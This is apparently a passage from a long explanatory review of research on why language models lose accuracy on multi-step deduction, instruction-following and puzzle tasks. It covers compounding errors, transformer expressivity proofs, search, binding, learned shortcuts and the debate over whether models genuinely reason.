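At that rate, a model would solve a puzzle requiring 1,000 deductions 90% of the time. GPT-5 solved only 6 of Berdoz and colleagues' 105 hardest puzzles. Deductions are probably more error-prone than additions, but the size of the gap suggests that another difference matters too. The researchers supplied the plan in the addition task, whereas a model solving a puzzle has to work out which deduction to make next.

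### Following many instructions at once

The most detailed data on how failures combine come from writing tasks. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 models to write short texts that followed between 1 and 12 instructions. For example, a model might have to write an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program checked whether each text followed every instruction, and other software rejected impossible combinations.

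GPT-5.5 did best, satisfying the whole list at least half the time with up to six instructions but not with seven. For 12 of the 15 models, the success rate dropped below half at three instructions or fewer.

Vasileva tested whether particular instructions interfere with each other and found little sign of it. The average correlation between failures on two instructions was 0.07. The few strong correlations, of about 0.5, were mostly between instructions that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every instruction that requires a certain number of sentences. Vasileva concludes that the failures are nearly independent and that the chance of satisfying all the instructions is approximately the product of the chances of satisfying each one.

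Treating failures as independent works fairly well for pairs of instructions but not for whole lists. With eight instructions, the models satisfied each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Raising 40.7% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%. Much of the gap comes from wide differences between models, but doing the calculation separately for each model and averaging still gives only 1.5%. Some failures must therefore occur together. For instance, a refusal or an unfinished answer can fail every instruction at once.

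Each instruction also became harder to follow as others were added. GPT-5.5 satisfied 98.4% of instructions given alone and 80.2% of those given in groups of eight. If failures were independent, an accuracy of 98.4% per instruction would mean following all eight instructions in 88% of groups, while 80.2% would mean doing so in 17%. Most of the loss therefore comes from the decline in accuracy on each instruction, which compounding does not explain.

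As the list of instructions grew, models still reliably avoided a forbidden word but quickly lost accuracy on instructions that require keeping count throughout the text. Asking them to plan first did not help. Letting a model revise its answer, or counting the best of five attempts, raised the number of instructions it could handle by one or two. Five attempts brought only about two-fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts, because the models tended to fail on the same prompts each time. GPT-4o's 128 attempts at each grid puzzle showed the same pattern.

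Token limits affect these results. Most models could write only 4,096 tokens. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was allowed more, its success rate dropped below half at five instructions instead of three. Because this ceiling moved with the token limit, it is unlikely to be a fixed capacity. Vasileva remarks that a ceiling of five or six is close to estimates of human working memory, but does not claim a shared cause.

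Following instructions also differs from deducing from clues. A reader can check each instruction against the finished text separately, and a model can satisfy seven while failing the eighth. In a grid puzzle, the solver uses one clue to narrow down what another means, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. Adding a clue often makes a puzzle easier, but adding an instruction never makes a writing task easier. The study is therefore good evidence that failures accumulate when a model has many requirements to meet, but only indirect evidence about deduction.

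### Easy tasks that take many steps

Tests at Google DeepMind come closer to deduction. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses problems that become more tedious without requiring any new skill. In one, the model sees a logical formula and four ways of assigning "true" or "false" to its variables, and has to pick the one that makes the formula true. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table below gives accuracy in percent for formulas with eight variables.

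| Depth of the formula | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98 | 98 | 68 |
| 8 | 80 | 78 | 45 |
| 12 | 43 | 38 | 35 |

A solver can evaluate such a formula mechanically, by working out the innermost parts and combining them until one value remains. But the number of parts can double with each level, from 16 at depth 4 to as many as 4,096 at depth 12, so a small error rate per step could produce this decline.

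Even counting how often words appear in a text became unreliable as the number of words to count grew. DeepSeek-R1 got credit for a problem if any of its five attempts was right. In paragraphs of at least 150 words, it succeeded 90% of the time when it had to count one word, 55% with three words and 35% with six. o1 was almost perfect on these problems, but its score fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in texts of 2,000 words.

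Malek and colleagues attribute much of the decline to accumulated errors. They also found models guessing, losing track of intermediate values and copying variables wrongly, but their scores don't measure how much each of these contributed. Some tasks also require trying alternatives, such as planning a trip through eight cities within a budget. This may be why DeepSeek-R1's score on maps of 20 cities fell from 55% with five required cities to 5% with eight. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

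### How much can one pass through the network do?

Today's language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, all token positions gather information from other positions in parallel, through a mechanism called attention. The layers run one after another, so one pass has a fixed number of consecutive stages, however long the text is. If a conclusion takes more consecutive steps than the network has stages, the model may be unable to reach it without writing out intermediate steps.

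Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a simple version of this. In their problem, a model reads a text that lists everyone's mother and then everyone's profession, and it must give the profession of John's mother. Answering takes two lookups, and the second depends on the result of the first. Mathematicians call this function composition.

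The proof treats a single layer as a conversation between three people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye does not know that only Helen matters, so her message has to describe everyone's profession. With $n$ people and $n$ possible professions, that takes about $n \log_2 n$ bits.

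A layer can pass on only a limited amount of information from Faye's part of the text. If it has $H$ attention heads (units that gather information in parallel), and each passes on $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each, plus one more number for scaling, the limit is $H(d+1)b$ bits. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong whenever

$$H(d+1)b < n \log_2 n.$$

A layer with 64 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on about 132,000 bits. The theorem would then apply only to texts that describe roughly 10,000 people or more, and puzzles with seven houses are far smaller. Even for texts that large, the theorem never guarantees an error rate above one third. Real models also have dozens of layers, so one layer can find Helen and a later one can look up her profession.

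*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. It proves that a network with $L$ layers cannot carry out a certain sequence of $L$ compositions if $Hdb \le n^{2^{-4L}}$. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* presented this proof as evidence that some compositional problems will always be beyond such models. However, the condition is met only when the problem size $n$ is enormous. With two layers and an $Hdb$ of just 2, $n$ would have to be at least $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. Networks may fail on much smaller problems, because proofs of this kind allow them to encode information in far more sophisticated ways than attention does. Peng and colleagues point this out about their own proof.

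Another line of proofs compares transformers with standard classes of problems in computer science. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this work, which treats a transformer's layers like the layers of an electronic circuit. A central result is that one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that a computer with enough processors can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) attributes this limit to the same design that makes transformers fast to train. The network processes all positions at once, which lets developers train it on enormous amounts of text but rules out long sequences of dependent steps in one pass.

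Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that deciding what follows from a set of facts and if-then rules is outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve all such problems, regardless of its training. The RuleTaker questions of 2020 are problems of this type, but they were too small for the result to apply directly.

### What does writing restore?

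Each token the model writes starts another pass through the network, and that pass can use everything written so far. A long answer therefore provides many more sequential steps of computation than the network has layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much computational power these steps add for an input of $n$ tokens.

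| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, but still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About $n$ | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as following five cups as someone swaps them |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a power of $n$ |

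Researchers have proved the limit in the first row. The claim about one-way streets in the second row also depends on an unproven but widely accepted conjecture. The last row follows from a construction in which a transformer simulates one step of a simple computer with each token it writes. Problems with facts and if-then rules belong in that row, so a transformer can in principle solve all of them if it writes enough.

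The theorems about single passes therefore do not limit a model that is allowed to write at length. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs more and more written steps as a composition problem grows, but this does not make the problem unsolvable. Merrill and Sabharwal describe what a slightly idealised transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting. Real models also have a maximum text length, whereas the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit.

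If this explanation is right, models without written reasoning should fail after a few dependent steps, larger versions should do only slightly better, and writing out the reasoning should restore most of the lost accuracy. The evidence matches all three predictions. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.2 got most questions wrong once it had to link two equalities. Switching reasoning on removed nearly all of GPT-5.6 Luna's errors on deep questions.

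But real models fail on much easier problems than those the theorems rule out. When Sinha and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. As the researchers acknowledge, addition can be done in parallel, so no theorem rules out a transformer adding far longer lists in one pass. The architecture explains why some limit exists, but where a given model fails seems to depend mostly on its training.

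### Do the puzzles need too much search?

When a solver can deduce nothing more with certainty, it has to guess, and the number of guesses can grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Lin and colleagues describe grid puzzles in general as NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in every case. Peng and colleagues make the weaker point that logic puzzles can be translated into SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. Easy problems can be translated into SAT too, so this alone does not show that the puzzles are hard.

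Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems, such as these puzzles, have no fast solution method. If they are right, the theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal implies that a model whose answer length grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size must fail on some sufficiently large puzzles. The same limit applies to people and conventional programs, so it does not explain why models fail on puzzles that a program solves easily.

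Programs easily solve puzzles of the sizes used in the benchmarks. The largest puzzles of Skaisgiris and colleagues have eight houses and ten attributes, which allows about $10^{46}$ arrangements. When gpt-oss-20b translated the clues, their solver still completed most of the set that includes these puzzles. The solver avoids trying most arrangements because each choice rules out a large share of the others.

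Even so, a search that is trivial for a program can take a language model many tokens. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. Given 2, 4, 6 and 6, one solution is (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. There are at most 7,680 ways to order the numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets. A program can check them all almost instantly, but a model that spent ten tokens on each would need more than 75,000 tokens. The model has to recognise promising combinations instead of checking every one.

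Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, compared this game with tasks that have a fixed procedure. They tested five models from late 2024 and early 2025 on four sets of 25 problems. Every model got at least 86% of the basic arithmetic right but did worst on the game. Rahman and Mishra write that the models "consistently failed" at it and conclude that search is a major bottleneck.

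That wording is too strong for o1, the best model. It scored 90% over all four sets, so it must have solved at least 60% of the games even if it made no mistakes on the other three sets. The comparison still shows that a model can carry out each operation reliably but be much less reliable at deciding which operations to try.

If search is the problem, accuracy should depend on how much guessing a puzzle needs, and earlier results fit this. Most models in Lin and colleagues' study struggled once puzzles caused many solver conflicts. Claude Opus 5.5 did far worse on the very hard Sudokus than on the Snowflake ones, even though it wrote much more on the very hard ones.

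Models also fail on problems that require no search, so search cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. A program can solve the Tents puzzles of Estermann and Wattenhofer and the Prolog problems of Al-Negheimish and colleagues without guessing, but models did badly on the largest of each. Accumulated errors, or answers that stop too early, explain these failures better.

### How do models keep track of what belongs together?

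A model that reads "Peter drinks tea, Arnold drinks water, Eric drinks milk" has to store which drink belongs to whom. Researchers call this binding. If binding fails, the model can store every name and drink correctly and still match Eric with water.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) compares three ways in which a network might retrieve Eric's drink. The positional mechanism uses the fact that Eric is in the third pair to return the third pair's drink. The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the word "Eric". The reflexive mechanism follows a stored pointer directly to the word "milk". Earlier studies mostly supported the positional mechanism, but their evidence weakened as the number of pairs grew. This would matter for large puzzles, where a model that relies on position might confuse one pair with another.

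Puzzles also have several attributes per person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that models store such information in something like a table. Each combination of an entity and a relation, such as the second person and their country, has its own place in a roughly grid-shaped pattern in the network's internal activity. The model uses that place to retrieve the answer, such as France. A logic grid puzzle needs a very similar table, so models apparently have a suitable format for the facts they read. It is harder to tell whether they can keep such a table accurate while deductions fill it in.

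In *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, Kobrosly (2026) studied relations that link more than two items. A model's internal state for each token is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Kobrosly measured whether the tokens in a relation had a consistent orientation, as three arrows can form a left-handed or a right-handed arrangement. In three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the orientation was more consistent for tokens from true relations than for scrambled combinations of the same tokens. The effect was strongest when the measure used exactly as many tokens as the relation linked, from three to six.

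Changing these states also changed the answers. In an experiment with 32 prompts, Kobrosly altered a grid of "yes" and "no" marks so that the correct answer changed. In the two larger models, moving the marks' states back towards their original arrangement restored the original answer. Making random changes of the same size, or shifting all the states together without restoring their arrangement, had almost no effect.

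The internal pattern did not fade steadily as the number of items grew in any of the three models, and in the largest it was stronger with five and six items than with three. If models could relate only about four items at once, we might expect the pattern to fade at five or six. However, measurements for different numbers of items are hard to compare, and a single researcher ran the study on one family of models. The study shows that models represent a relation as a whole, but it does not show that their accuracy drops when this representation breaks down.

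No study has connected binding failures to the decline in accuracy on deductive puzzles, and the indirect evidence is mixed. If binding often failed at these sizes, models should struggle to look up facts in large puzzles. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment, no model's first answer to a shallow question was the wrong value the user was about to suggest. Binding may be less reliable over thousands of tokens of reasoning, which could explain the friendships that reasoning models invented in Heyman and Zylberberg's party puzzles.

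### Habits that work on short problems

Training rewards any method that produces right answers on the training problems. If those problems are short, a shortcut can do as well as a method that works at any length. A model that learns the shortcut should then fail on problems longer than those it was trained on, even if they need no new kind of step.

Dziri and colleagues found this in multiplication as well as in puzzles. According to Quanta Magazine, they trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit problems. It did very well on new problems of the same kinds but got only 2% right on four-digit by three-digit problems, even though someone who had learned the general method would need just a few more steps to solve them.

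Models also take shortcuts in their written reasoning. Malek and colleagues saw models look for quick ways to eliminate some of the options in the formula task, which works only when the formulas are small. In travel planning, models often tried a few routes and then declared the problem impossible. Failing to find a route this way is weak evidence that none exists, unless the map is so small that a few routes are nearly all there are.

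A similar habit, treating a failure to find a proof as evidence against the conclusion, would explain why so many models wrongly answer "no" or "unprovable" on long problems. The RuleTaker models, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning off, and the reasoning models on the Prolog problems all made this error. A failed search is good evidence when the text is short enough to search completely, but it becomes weaker evidence as the text grows. Random slips alone would not make models favor one answer so strongly.

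Training also affects how large a problem can get before accuracy drops. Both the RuleTaker models and the small Sudoku network of Davis and colleagues solved much larger problems after training on problems slightly larger than before. Neither architecture changed, so architectural limits cannot explain the earlier failures.

Malek and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar wording makes logic harder. They asked models to find the negation of a formula whose variables were single letters, words about films, or random strings of 20 characters. Their results don't consistently support their claim that single letters were always easiest. On the deepest formulas, o1 scored 75% with letters, 80% with film words and 62% with random strings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both letters and random strings. Familiar wording seems to help some models, but the depth of the formula mattered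 more.

### Which cause fits which result?

| Observed pattern | Explanation that fits best | Explanation that fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls roughly exponentially as problems grow | Accumulated errors | A fixed limit on the number of clues, which would produce a sudden drop |
| Models answering at once fail after two or three dependent steps, and written reasoning restores most of the loss | Limits of a single pass, with training determining where they start | Misread clues, which writing would not necessarily correct |
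| Very hard Sudokus take many more tokens than Snowflake Sudokus, and models solve fewer of them | Search | The number of clues |
| Reasoning models fail on large Tents grids and long Prolog proofs | Accumulated errors or answers that stop too early | Search, since neither task requires guessing |
| Models fail just beyond the sizes in their training data | Learned shortcuts | Limits of the architecture |
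| Models increasingly answer "no" or "unprovable" on longer problems | Learned shortcuts | Random slips, which would not favour one answer |
| Repeated attempts often fail on the same problems | Search or learned shortcuts | Independent random errors |
| Reasoning models invent a link that the problem does not contain | Possibly a failure of binding | Search |

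## Does the drop show that models do not genuinely reason?

The drop alone does not show that models do not genuinely reason, because a system with a sound method and a small error rate would also fail on large problems. Several models from 2024 and 2025 failed when researchers changed a problem's names or numbers without making it harder, and this is better evidence against robust reasoning. However, a model has settled a mathematical question that had been open for decades, which shows what models can do at their best but not how reliably they do it.

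### Three meanings of "genuine reasoning"

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the phrase for different abilities:

- Getting right answers to new problems. The evidence is accuracy on problems that a model can't have memorised, such as newly generated puzzles.
- Following a valid procedure inside. Accuracy can't establish this, because a remembered answer or a lucky guess looks the same from outside. The relevant evidence is the written steps, the pattern of errors and experiments on the network's internal activity.
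- Applying a rule regardless of wording or size. The evidence comes from comparing versions of a problem that differ only in names, numbers or length.

Either of these abilities can exist without the other. A mathematician who proves a new theorem may still make mistakes when adding a long column of figures, while a pocket calculator adds reliably but can't solve a new kind of problem.

In a survey titled *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) make a related distinction between failing a task outright and doing well at it in a way that small changes can disrupt. They say it is controversial whether models use a human-like procedure, and they do not try to settle the question.

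### The argument from collapse

The best-known case that models do not genuinely reason is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers published in June 2025. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
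| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Depends on the arrangement |

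The main experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. Each model produced 25 answers per puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens for each.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models were at least as accurate as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On large ones, both scored zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy reached zero, even though they were mostly far below the token limit.

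Two further results seemed especially damaging. *The Illusion of Thinking* found no real improvement when the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping included the solution method. Claude's mistakes followed no consistent pattern. In Tower of Hanoi, it made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It solved nearly every five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet failed at an 11-move River Crossing. The researchers suggest that River Crossing examples are rarer on the web, so the models had probably seen fewer of them in training.

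The argument that many readers drew from this can be set out in four premises:

1. A system that reasons its way through a puzzle has a method that works at any size.
2. Such a system would get worse only gradually as the puzzle grows.
3. The models go from high accuracy to zero within a few sizes.
4. Nothing unrelated to reasoning, such as a limit on output, explains the fall.

If all four hold, the models must be relying on patterns that work only for small puzzles. The Apple researchers draw a narrower conclusion, that the models fail to develop "generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, goes further and cites the results as support for the view that such models can't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem in their training data.

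Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns puzzles that grow without gaining clues. Tower of Hanoi has the same few rules with ten disks as with three, and each move depends only on where the disks are now. Extra disks make the solution longer but give the solver no new statements to combine. Checker Jumping is similar. River Crossing is closer to a clue puzzle because every crossing has to satisfy several restrictions at once, but larger versions have no more rules than smaller ones. These puzzles therefore mainly test whether a model can carry out a long procedure.

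### Were the puzzles fair?

The quickest replies disputed the premise that nothing else explains the drop. One of Lawsen's two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) was that Tower of Hanoi solutions become too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, twelve disks need some 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, which is over the limit. Models also sometimes cut their answers short, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

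The other objection was that the models lost marks for failing to solve some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. With six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, it is impossible to get everyone across.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models know the method, but the program is a textbook example that they have probably seen many times, and writing a program is a different skill from carrying out its steps.

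According to The Decoder, a news site, the reply was never meant as a genuine rebuttal, and Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its objection about impossible puzzles is still correct. Its objection about length is much weaker, because most models collapsed before nine disks, and a nine-disk solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen partly concedes this.

The Apple researchers answered both points in a longer version of *The Illusion of Thinking*. They removed the Tower of Hanoi results for more than twelve disks and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. Models still failed on smaller puzzles. With eight disks, they typically made their first mistake at about move 40 of 255, long before length could be an issue. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs.

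A rerun with a stronger model supports each side of the debate on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still struggled starting at about eight disks. When two copies took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

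On solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The solution takes nearly 200 crossings but follows a simple pattern in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across, a pair at a time. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings work. So the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty, and the model could repeat a suitable rule far beyond the size at which earlier models had failed.

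Researchers also disagree about whether to test models without tools. The Apple researchers compare a model that uses software to a student who wants a computer to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the model alone when products such as ChatGPT include a tool for running code. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Someone who wants a correct timetable should judge the whole system, but if a program does the deduction, the result is little evidence of whether the model could have done it.

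### Would a sound reasoner get worse gradually?

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that genuine reasoning should degrade gradually. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) state this as their hypothesis in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, and expect pattern matching to collapse instead. They tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, graph colouring and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain difficulty, and they concluded that the models rely on brittle shortcuts.

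But their own account of Tower of Hanoi contradicts the hypothesis. They point out that small errors at each step would compound into a sharp collapse, because every extra disk doubles the number of moves. With a 1% chance of error per move, the success rate would fall from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. A system could therefore produce that curve even if it attempted the right method every time.

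Their definition of a collapse does not help distinguish the cases. They place the threshold where accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point. How abrupt the fall looks also depends on the scale, and it would look much more gradual if plotted against the number of moves instead of disks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the alternative explanation directly. They assume that the network's attention mechanism is slightly imprecise, that these imprecisions add up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. This gives a formula for accuracy $a$ in terms of task length $c$, with two adjustable numbers. One, $r$, measures the noise. The other, $q$, is roughly the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When $q = 2$, the formula reduces to

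$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With $r$ set to 0.0001 for illustration, it gives these accuracies:

| Task length | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |

Accuracy stays almost perfect at first and then drops steeply, although nothing about the method changes between short and long tasks.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula against the results of three reasoning models on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. In their Tower of Hanoi task, the disks had shuffled labels, so the model could not reproduce a memorized solution, and the prompt explained how to work out which disk to move at each turn. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, closely following the formula. They conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated errors and not from a failure of reasoning.

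The Apple researchers had tried to rule out random errors by switching off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens. The model then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with the randomness on. This shows that random token choices did not cause the collapse, but it doesn't rule out the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise inside the network before it chooses a token.

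A good fit does not prove the mechanism, since other processes could produce a similar curve. The formula also failed completely in one case, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the model's errors were so erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to use one method, its results followed the formula. If they are right, the model had a valid rule for addition but did not apply it consistently.

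Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that some errors are systematic. They gave models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and asked for each move in a separate prompt that showed only the current position, so mistakes could not build up in the text. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was low at every step. In large Checker Jumping puzzles, it made almost no errors at most positions but was wrong more than half the time at a few.

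A majority vote over many attempts did not help at those positions, because the model kept making the same mistake. The difficult positions also differed from model to model, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. This is evidence against the view that the model reasons soundly with occasional lapses, since it was given the rule and repeatedly misapplied it in particular situations.

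The mistakes were often correctable, though. Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini plan eight moves ahead, then combined the overlapping plans. This way, it solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves. When they had asked for one move at a time and used voting, it had failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour. The model's plans evidently contained information about the right move that it did not use in its immediate answers.

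### What happens when only the wording changes?

If a model solves a problem but fails a reworded version with the same length and structure, errors that build up over a long solution can't explain the failure. Rewording a problem is therefore a better test than adding clues of whether a model applies a rule in general.

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, built a collection called Mystery-Zebra from two famous logic grid puzzles, the Zebra puzzle and the similar Einstein's puzzle. Both have five houses and five categories, and their solutions are widely available online. For each puzzle, Beyer and Reed wrote 19 variants with the same logical structure. Some only made the phrasing uniform. Others replaced between one and five categories, such as drinks with hobbies. Still others kept the categories but replaced every item, so that yellow became azure.

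GPT-4o filled in the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. With all five categories replaced, it got about 20% of the cells right, which is what guessing would achieve. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two categories replaced and worse with more than two.

The drop is easier to explain if the models had never solved the original puzzle by reasoning than if they could reason about drinks but not about hobbies. Puzzles of this size belong to Lin and colleagues' extra-large class, where both models failed most of the new puzzles. Changing the words removed the help from memory and left roughly the accuracy expected for the size.

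Beyer and Reed's other results fit this explanation. Qwen 2.5-72B did about as well as the GPT models on the original Einstein puzzle. On newly generated puzzles with only four items per category, it got between 22% and 30% of the cells right, while guessing would get 25%. Mystery-Zebra is thus strong evidence that a high score on a famous puzzle is a poor measure of reasoning, but weaker evidence that wording affects how a model reasons on new puzzles.

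*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) provides that evidence with a much smaller problem, called "Alice in Wonderland". Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and four sisters, the answer is five, because Alice is also his sister.

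Changing the two numbers does not make the problem harder, yet GPT-4 answered correctly almost every time with one pair and almost never with another. Nezhurina and colleagues ran each version 60 times, so chance does not explain the difference. They also asked control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. That answer is again the number of sisters plus one, and the models gave it reliably. The models could therefore read the numbers, work out that Alice is a girl and add one, but they did not reliably recognise that the question about her brother called for the same step.

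Publishing the problem seems to have changed the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, was nearly perfect on the original but did badly on a similar version that the researchers had not yet published. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after the researchers trained it on examples of the original. The training taught it to answer one form of the question but not the general rule.

They tested later reasoning models on less familiar versions, including one that replaces the brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares the models' accuracy, in percent, on that version and on MATH-500, a set of advanced school mathematics problems.

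| Model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3 | 0.3 |

The reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones on average, but for most of them the score still depended heavily on the numbers in the question. The exceptions were o1-preview and o3-mini, whose scores averaged over 70% on the newer versions and varied little. They may have learned a more general method or trained on similar questions, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

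These results show that most of the tested models did not apply a simple rule consistently when the numbers changed. They don't show that this is true of language models in general, because all the tested models date from 2025 or earlier and the problems come from a handful of templates, a limitation that Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge.

Wording also affects people's accuracy. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave people and five models a list of relationships and asked questions such as who the friend of Amber's parent is. In half of the questions, letters replaced the names and relationships, so "Amber" became h and "friend" became x. Accuracy fell from 85% to 74% for people and from 95% to 80% for the models.

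The percentages are not directly comparable, since the models also answered longer questions. On questions of the same length, the effect of the letters did not differ significantly between people and models, although with only 32 people the analysis could have missed a difference. A moderate loss of accuracy with unfamiliar symbols is therefore a poor reason to deny that models genuinely reason, unless we deny it of people too. GPT-4's accuracy, however, swung between almost 0% and almost 100%, which would be surprising in an adult who understood the question.

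### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A native English speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows English grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) and argued that a fair comparison must account for the different constraints on people and machines.

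In Halford's experiments, people's accuracy dropped steeply when they had to relate four or five variables at once. Nobody concludes from this that people do not reason, so it would be inconsistent to conclude that models do not reason just because their accuracy curve has a similar shape.

The distinction can also be used to excuse any failure. It is useful only if it predicts that performance will recover once some obstacle is removed, which sometimes happens. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered on Yang and colleagues' deep questions with reasoning switched on, and by planning ahead, o4-mini got past positions where it had repeatedly failed. These models had an ability that the more restrictive tests did not reveal.

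In other cases, giving models room to write out their work was not enough. A person who loses track of the Tower of Hanoi in their head can usually finish it with pencil and paper, and a reasoning model's written text serves the same purpose. Yet the models in *The Illusion of Thinking* still went wrong with ample room to write and the method in the prompt. Goedecke argues in a blog post that including the method could not have helped, because the models had already learned it from their training data. That is plausible for Tower of Hanoi but less so for Checker Jumping, which the Apple researchers think is less familiar. Even if he is right, his argument explains only why the prompt made no difference, not why models that have learned a method can't carry it out for 255 moves.

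### Do wrong reasons cancel a right answer?

A right answer with a wrong explanation is poor evidence that a model followed a valid procedure, especially when there are few possible answers. In the Alice problem, some weak models made several mistakes that happened to produce the right number. Nezhurina and colleagues found these cases by hand and marked them as wrong. On the longest Prolog problems, fewer than half of GPT-5.5's correct "unprovable" answers named the missing fact.

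It makes sense to give a model no credit for reasoning when it guesses, but a guess about one statement doesn't cancel the credit for correctly proving another.

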